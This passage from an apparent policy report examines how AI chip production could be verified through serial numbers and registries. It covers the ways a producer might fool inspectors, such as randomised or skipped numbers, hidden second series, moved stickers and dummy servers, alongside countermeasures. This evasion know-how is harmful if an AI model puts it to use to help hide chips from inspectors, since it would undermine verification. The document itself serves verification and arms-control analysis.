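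Such checks cannot find chips in a secret warehouse. A serial-number estimate could show that the chips exist, but only if their number exceeded the estimate's likely error.

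## How a producer could defeat the estimate and what would limit that

A producer could defeat the estimate by hiding its output or by making outsiders believe a false figure. Hiding is easier because the producer only has to make its serial numbers useless, but the analyst will usually realise that the method has failed. To plant a false figure, the producer has to keep the numbers looking like an ordinary series. If it succeeds, the analyst may never notice.

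A chipmaker that is secretly breaking a production limit would gain more from serial numbers that give a false estimate than from unreadable ones. Unreadable numbers would make inspectors suspicious, while an estimate that matches the chipmaker's declared output would help hide the extra chips. A country that wants to look strong may prefer an estimate that is far too high.

The analyst's interval would not widen in either case. Simon notes that the Bayesian estimate leaves out uncertainty about whether the sampling was uniform. It also leaves out uncertainty about whether the numbering was honest. Thirty accelerators from a rigged series would still appear to give a total accurate to about 3%.

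### Leaving the numbers off

The simplest defence is to stop printing serial numbers on the outside of the product. This would defeat an analyst who has only photographs, as did most of those studying the Geran-2, or one who buys an accelerator that no longer starts.

Hiding the serial number printed on an accelerator would do little to stop anyone who can run it from learning the number. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs report their serial numbers to standard software, so Nvidia would have to change the software as well. Its customers would then lose the number they quote when one accelerator out of thousands fails. Nvidia could show the number only to customers with a password, but any of their employees could still copy it down.

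Other companies' serial numbers would also remain on the memory, the circuit board and the server. German tank assemblers removed their names from their tanks during the war, but analysts could still identify them from other markings. A chipmaker would have to persuade each of its suppliers to give up useful markings, and every supplier it asked would learn that the chipmaker had something to hide.

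### Random and encrypted numbers

A more thorough defence is to keep serial numbers but assign them in no particular order. Apple has done this with its products, though perhaps for unrelated reasons. Its older serial numbers had 12 characters. The first three gave the place of manufacture, the next two the year and week, and the last four the model, colour and storage capacity. The other three presumably distinguished devices that were otherwise the same.

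In March 2021 Apple told its support staff that future products would have random serial numbers of 8 to 14 characters, containing none of this information (MacRumors, *Apple Planning Switch to Randomized Serial Numbers for Future Products*, 2021). The first such product appears to have been a purple iPhone 12, which had a 10-character number (MacRumors, *Apple Begins Transition to Randomized Serial Numbers With Purple iPhone 12*, 2021).

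If each of the ten characters can be any digit or letter, there are 36^10 possible serial numbers, or about 3.7 quadrillion.

If a producer draws serial numbers at random from a range larger than its output, the highest number in a sample reflects only the size of that range. Suppose a chipmaker picks its numbers at random from 1 to 100 million, and an analyst records 30 of them. The highest will on average be about 30/31 of 100 million, or 96.8 million. From that number, the standard formula gives an estimate of 100 million, whether the chipmaker has made 50,000 accelerators or five million.

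The chipmaker can still trace its products by keeping a table of the random numbers or by encrypting an ordinary running count. A toy version of encryption works for up to 100 tanks:

serial number = remainder when 37 × count is divided by 101

The first five tanks get the numbers 37, 74, 10, 47 and 84. Because 101 is a prime number, no two of the first 100 tanks get the same number. To decode a number, the maker multiplies it by 71 and again takes the remainder after dividing by 101. For example, 10 times 71 is 710, which leaves a remainder of 3, so the number 10 belongs to the third tank.

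An analyst who had captured all five tanks would calculate

84 × (1 + 1/5) − 1 ≈ 100

The estimate is 20 times too high, because 100 is the number of possible serial numbers. This code would soon be broken, because anyone with a few tanks in order of manufacture would notice that each number is 37 more than the last, except where the count wraps around at 101. Serial numbers encrypted with a modern cipher and a secret key have no such pattern.

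Encrypting serial numbers costs little. Much of the cost comes from changing over to the new format, and other companies bear some of it. MacRumors' *Apple Preparing Rollout of New Randomized Product Serial Numbers* (2021) reports that Apple told its dealers to make sure their systems and warehouses could handle both the old and new formats. After the change, customers need a website where they can check each number for recalls.

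Random serial numbers don't defeat mark-recapture, which only needs each chip to keep the same number. A producer that changes one set of numbers may also leave others unchanged. MacRumors reports that Apple's change did not affect IMEI numbers, which identify phones to mobile networks.

A chipmaker also cannot renumber what it has already sold. Apple left the old format on products that were already shipping. If an AI chipmaker did the same, an analyst could use the old series as a yardstick for the new one. Imagine that serial numbers show that the chipmaker had made 400,000 accelerators by the time it switched. Inspectors later examine 1,000 accelerators at random and find that 400 have old-style numbers. The old accelerators are therefore about two-fifths of the total:

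400,000 / 0.4 = 1,000,000

The typical error from chance is about 4%. The estimate would be too high if many of the old accelerators were no longer in use. If owners had scrapped a tenth of them, the inspectors would find only about 375 old ones in their sample of a thousand and estimate 1.07 million. The estimate would be too low if the newest accelerators had not yet reached the places that inspectors visit. The method would work for a few years after a switch, while both kinds were still common.

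### Skipped numbers

A producer that wants to look bigger than it is can skip serial numbers. From 1937, Britain left gaps in the serial numbers of its military aircraft to hide how many it had. It spread one order of 200 Manchester bombers over six blocks of numbers between L7276 and L7584. That range contains 309 numbers, so an analyst who assumed Britain had used them all would have overestimated the order by 55%.

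The largest of the five gaps was 47 numbers long, and the others were between 12 and 18. If an analyst had recorded 20 of the bombers, neighbouring recorded numbers within a block would have been about ten apart on average. The gap of 47 might have looked suspicious, but the others would not have. If the analyst had recorded 100 bombers, the average spacing would have been two, and all five gaps would have been obvious.

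A chipmaker could hide its skipped numbers much better by spreading them out. If it added a random number from 1 to 5 to the last serial number each time, its serial numbers would rise three times as fast as its output on average. A small sample would look uniform, so neither the gap test that wartime analysts used on Continental's tyres nor the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would detect the skips. This would take the producer little effort, since its own records would show which numbers it had used.

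An inspector with access to a factory could detect skipped serial numbers by reading the number on every accelerator in a week's output. If two-thirds of the numbers in the range never appeared, the chipmaker must have skipped them or sent those accelerators elsewhere. An outsider would have to rely on a rougher check, such as whether the estimate exceeded what the chipmaker's supply of wafers or memory allowed.

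Skipping serial numbers can help a state conceal extra chips, even though it makes the estimate too high, because it gives the state an excuse for the discrepancy. If a state declares 400,000 accelerators and inspectors estimate 600,000 from the serial numbers, the state can say that the chipmaker skipped a third of its numbers, and inspectors cannot easily prove otherwise.

An agreement could deal with this by requiring chipmakers to list all their unused serial numbers in advance. Any accelerator with a number on that list would be evidence of a violation. If the 200,000 extra accelerators existed and were as easy to reach as the rest, a random sample of ten accelerators would have a 98% chance of including at least one of the extras.

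### A second series for hidden chips

A producer can make the estimate too low by numbering its extra chips in a separate series. Separate numbering of V-2 test rockets and of the drones from Izhevsk had this effect by accident. A chipmaker could number its 400,000 declared accelerators from 1 to 400,000 and use a different prefix for another 100,000. An estimate from the main series would then support the false declaration.

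Numbering alone would not hide the extra accelerators for long. If they were as easy to find as the others, they would make up a fifth of what inspectors saw, and the chance that a sample of 30 included none of them would be 0.8^30, or about 1 in 800. The producer would therefore also have to keep them physically apart, with separate deliveries, spares and repairs.

The producer could instead reuse the numbers from 1 to 100,000. An extra accelerator that turned up by accident would then look ordinary, and the standard formula would still give about 400,000. Inspectors would notice only if they found two accelerators with the same number.

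Parts from outside suppliers are a weak point in both schemes. Suppose each accelerator has one power module, and the supplier numbers all the modules it makes for this customer in a single series. The 400,000 declared accelerators and the 100,000 secret ones draw on the same supply, so the module numbers on the declared ones will run up to about 500,000. From a sample of 30 accelerators, an analyst would estimate 100,000 more modules than declared accelerators, with a typical error of about 20,000 if the errors in the two estimates were independent.

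The surplus would justify questions, but it would not prove that secret accelerators existed. Parts production may have outpaced assembly, as with the V-1, or the extra modules could be spares or rejects. A state that controlled the whole supply chain could also order its suppliers to start second serial-number series of their own.

### Chips that nobody can sample

Hiding chips costs more than any numbering scheme but works against more kinds of analysis. If the hidden chips also had their own serial-number series, hiding them would defeat both serial-number estimation and mark-recapture. Even without a separate series, it would conceal the most recent output.

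Cold War arms-control analysts worried about the same problem with tanks and missiles. In *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, Fetter and Garwin (1989) imagine a country that uses its permitted tanks in peacetime and hides an illegal stock until shortly before a war. They note that the permitted tanks make this easier because soldiers can train on them. Programmers could likewise develop software on declared accelerators and then run it on hidden ones.

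For missiles, Fetter and Garwin suggest putting inspectors at the gates of all known production, test and repair facilities. A cheater would then need a second, secret set of facilities for the illegal missiles. A hidden data centre would also need its own technicians, spare parts and a large supply of electricity. Stored chips would need hardly anything, but the state could not use them until it was ready to risk discovery.

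Fetter and Garwin also calculate how well random searches might work, using the example of a country that has put 100 illegal missiles in an area that inspectors may enter. Each inspection covers 1% of the area and has a 20% chance of finding each missile there. On average an inspection finds 0.2 missiles, so its chance of finding at least one is about 18%. Four inspections a year would give an 80% chance of discovering the violation within two years.

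The search does well because the country has spread out its missiles, giving the inspectors 100 chances to find one. A state could instead put 100,000 accelerators in one building. If each inspection had the same 1% chance of covering that building and the same 20% chance of recognising what was inside, eight inspections would have less than a 2% chance of finding the accelerators.

Scher and Thiergart also expect secret data centres to be hard to detect. They would rather track chips from the start, because the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. They think whistleblower programmes and interviews are also likely to be effective, including for checking claims about chip production. A secret stock of 100,000 accelerators would involve people at the packaging plant, the warehouse and probably the chip designer, and one of them might talk.

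### Moving and replacing labels

In recent smuggling cases in the United States, smugglers tampered with labels after the product had left the factory. They wanted to hide where AI chips were going, not how many Nvidia had made, but a state could use the same techniques against inspectors.

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a December 2025 criminal complaint alleging that workers at several American warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels on GPUs with the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN". The shipping papers allegedly listed the goods as generic computer parts. A Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports in a related case, but the relabelling was still an allegation.

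A larger case involves about $2.5 billion worth of servers that a company in Southeast Asia bought from an American manufacturer. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants sent servers to China and put thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses for inspectors to see. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the manufacturer's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers during an audit in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the team saw dummies.

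That December, before an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, security cameras allegedly recorded two men using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto dummy servers and their boxes. One of the men, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to smuggle goods and obstruct justice (AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026)). One of the other two defendants has pleaded not guilty and the other is still at large, according to EconoTimes.

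Dummy servers with genuine stickers would hardly affect an estimate of total output, because the serial numbers would still come from the manufacturer's series and the highest would still be a real one. But the stickers would defeat a check on location, because an inspector would record as present a server that was actually in China.

To lower an estimate of its output, a producer would have to print false serial numbers, for example by reusing the numbers of failed accelerators on new ones. This would be easy at the factory, where a machine already prints the labels, but laborious once customers had the accelerators.

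Inspectors can guard against both kinds of tampering by switching the equipment on. A replica will not start, and a real accelerator will report a stored serial number that they can compare with the sticker. If half of the 2,107 servers had been dummies, a test of ten chosen at random would have had about a one in a thousand chance of including no dummies.

### Which identifiers are hardest to remove

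Stored numbers are more secure than stickers, but how much more depends on who is cheating. The fuses in a die can change in only one direction, so a smuggler may be able to spoil a fused identifier but cannot freely rewrite it. The chipmaker has more control because it decides what goes into the fuses and writes the software that reads them. Some of Nvidia's car chips already return only a scrambled version of the identifier.

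A chip could prove its identity with a private key, a secret number that it stores and never reveals. An inspector's computer would send the chip a random message, and only a device with the right key could produce the correct reply. Scher and Thiergart discuss using such a system to prove a chip's location, with distant servers also measuring how quickly the reply arrived. They warn that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, and that current chips would probably need better protection against tampering.

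The same attack would let a dummy impersonate a real accelerator. More simply, the chipmaker could keep a copy of each key it installs. Inspectors would need some assurance that each chip had created its own key and that nobody else had ever had it.

Markings on parts inside the package are hard for a cheater to remove without breaking the accelerator, but inspectors could not open thousands of packages to read them.

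Physical differences between dies may be the hardest feature to fake. No factory can make two dies exactly alike, and engineers can design circuits that turn the small electrical differences between them into a fingerprint. Fetter and Garwin similarly suggested that inspectors glue tags to tanks and record how ultrasound passed through each joint. A counterfeiter could never be sure they had copied every identifying detail.

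It is unclear whether inspectors could read such a fingerprint reliably on an AI accelerator. The electrical differences shift as a chip heats up and ages, and the chipmaker may have designed the circuit that measures them. Even a perfect fingerprint would show only whether two readings came from the same chip. That could support mark-recapture or expose a copied serial number, but fingerprints have no order, so they could not provide the highest number used in the tank formula.

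### A registry of permitted chips

If states have agreed to limit their chips, the agreement can require every permitted chip to have a registered identifier, so inspectors don't have to rely on the chipmaker's own serial numbers. An inspector who finds a chip without a registered identifier has direct evidence of a violation and doesn't have to estimate the total number of chips.

Fetter and Garwin proposed using tags to enforce limits on weapons. The two sides would make exactly as many tags as the treaty allowed weapons and attach one to each weapon. This turns a limit on numbers into a ban on untagged weapons, which is easier to enforce because one untagged tank proves a breach, while an estimate that a country has 5% too many tanks leads to an argument about the estimate.

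The number of chips to inspect depends on the share that the state has failed to register. If 1% of the chips within reach are unregistered, each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being registered, and the chance that all of 300 are is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

A random sample of 300 chips therefore has a 95% chance of including at least one that is not in the registry, whether there are 100,000 chips or 100 million.

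Random serial numbers would make invented ones easier to detect, although the tank formula doesn't work on them. If a registry contains every number from 1 to a million, a cheater can make up a number such as 523,118 and know it will pass. If the registry instead contains a million random ten-character strings, out of 3.7 quadrillion possible, an invented string has about 1 chance in 3.7 billion of being on the list.

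A cheater would therefore have to copy the identifiers of registered chips. Copies are much harder to find, because each one passes the check unless the inspectors also come across the original. The table gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of detection in a stock of one million chips, assuming that no two illegal chips share an identifier and that inspectors know nothing about where each chip should be.

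| Illegal chips as a share of the stock | Sample needed if their numbers are not in the registry | Sample needed if they copy registered numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 7,700 |
| 1% | 299 | about 17,300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 54,700 |

A registry that also records each chip's location would remove most of this advantage. An inspector would notice a copy in any data centre except the one where the original was registered. If the copies were elsewhere, checking about 300 chips would again be enough to detect a 1% share. Inspections would also have to be quick or simultaneous, so that the owner could not move the same registered chips from one site to the next.

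The identifier has to be on the right part. Fetter and Garwin observe that a tag on a tank's fender would be useless, because a crew could unbolt the fender and use it to get one tank after another past the inspectors. They prefer the turret, which is valuable and hard to remove. An AI server's casing and sticker are like the fender. The processor package is a better place for the identifier, because a server without it cannot do AI work.

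Arms-control treaties offer a partial precedent. START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), combined data exchanges, notifications and on-site inspections to confirm what each side had reported. But the two sides collected most of the information they needed with their own satellites and other technical means, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011). Because satellites can count missile silos but not accelerators inside a building, a chip agreement would depend far more on the registry and the inspections.

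A chip registry would also have to cover far more items than a weapons agreement. In *Tags*, Fetter and Garwin (1990) considered an agreement that might limit more than 140,000 weapons in 21 countries, and thought that checking them with human inspectors alone would be difficult, expensive and intrusive. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips, more than 140 times as many. Random sampling makes the checking manageable, but someone would still have to register every chip and record each sale, move and failure.

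### Trade secrets, access and older chips

A full registry would reveal much about who buys whose chips and where those chips are. Companies would want to keep this from competitors, and governments would worry about giving a rival a list of targets. A lot number in the identifier could also help outsiders work out a factory's yield. Random identifiers would avoid the yield problem, but the registry would still reveal customers and locations.

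One solution is to let inspectors ask about individual chips without seeing the whole list. Fetter and Garwin describe a neutral judge who holds a secret roster of tanks and answers only yes or no when asked whether a given tank may be in a given zone. They note that cryptography could replace the judge. For chips, the owner could hash each registry entry together with a secret random number and give the inspectors all the hashes in advance.

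When inspectors picked a chip, the owner would reveal its entry and random number, and the inspectors would check that these produced one of the hashes. The owner could not add an entry later, and the inspectors would learn nothing about the chips they had not picked. The secret random numbers would prevent inspectors from working out the other entries by hashing every likely combination of identifier and location.

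Some owners may not want inspectors to touch their chips, for fear of damage or spying. Nuclear-weapon states worry about this even more with their warheads. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* revisits the "Buddy Tag", a proposal from the early 1990s in which tags are kept separate from the warheads. During a short-notice inspection, the host has to show that it has a tag for each warhead. A data-centre owner could do the same for its accelerators, and inspectors who counted 1,000 accelerators and 950 tags would know that 50 accelerators were illegal. Inspectors would still need a way to tell an accelerator from a dummy, and the owner must not be able to bring in more tags once the inspection starts.

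An agreement also needs a clear definition of what to register. Fetter and Garwin warn that tags cannot make up for a vague definition, such as one that leaves it unclear whether an armed policeman is a soldier. Chipmakers could exploit similar ambiguities. A chip with some of its cores switched off might fall just below the threshold for registration, and a die in storage might not count until someone packaged it.

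None of this helps if inspectors never get near the illegal chips, for instance because they are in a closed military site. The problem would be worst at the start, when a state could leave some of its existing chips out of the first registry. Old serial numbers could help if they run in order, because the chipmaker assigned them before the agreement and many of the chips are now in other people's hands. If inspectors estimate from the serial numbers that the chipmaker made about a million accelerators, with an error of 3%, and owners worldwide register only 800,000, the difference is too large to be chance. The state could claim that the other 200,000 failed and were scrapped, but inspectors could reasonably ask to see the scrap or the records of its disposal.
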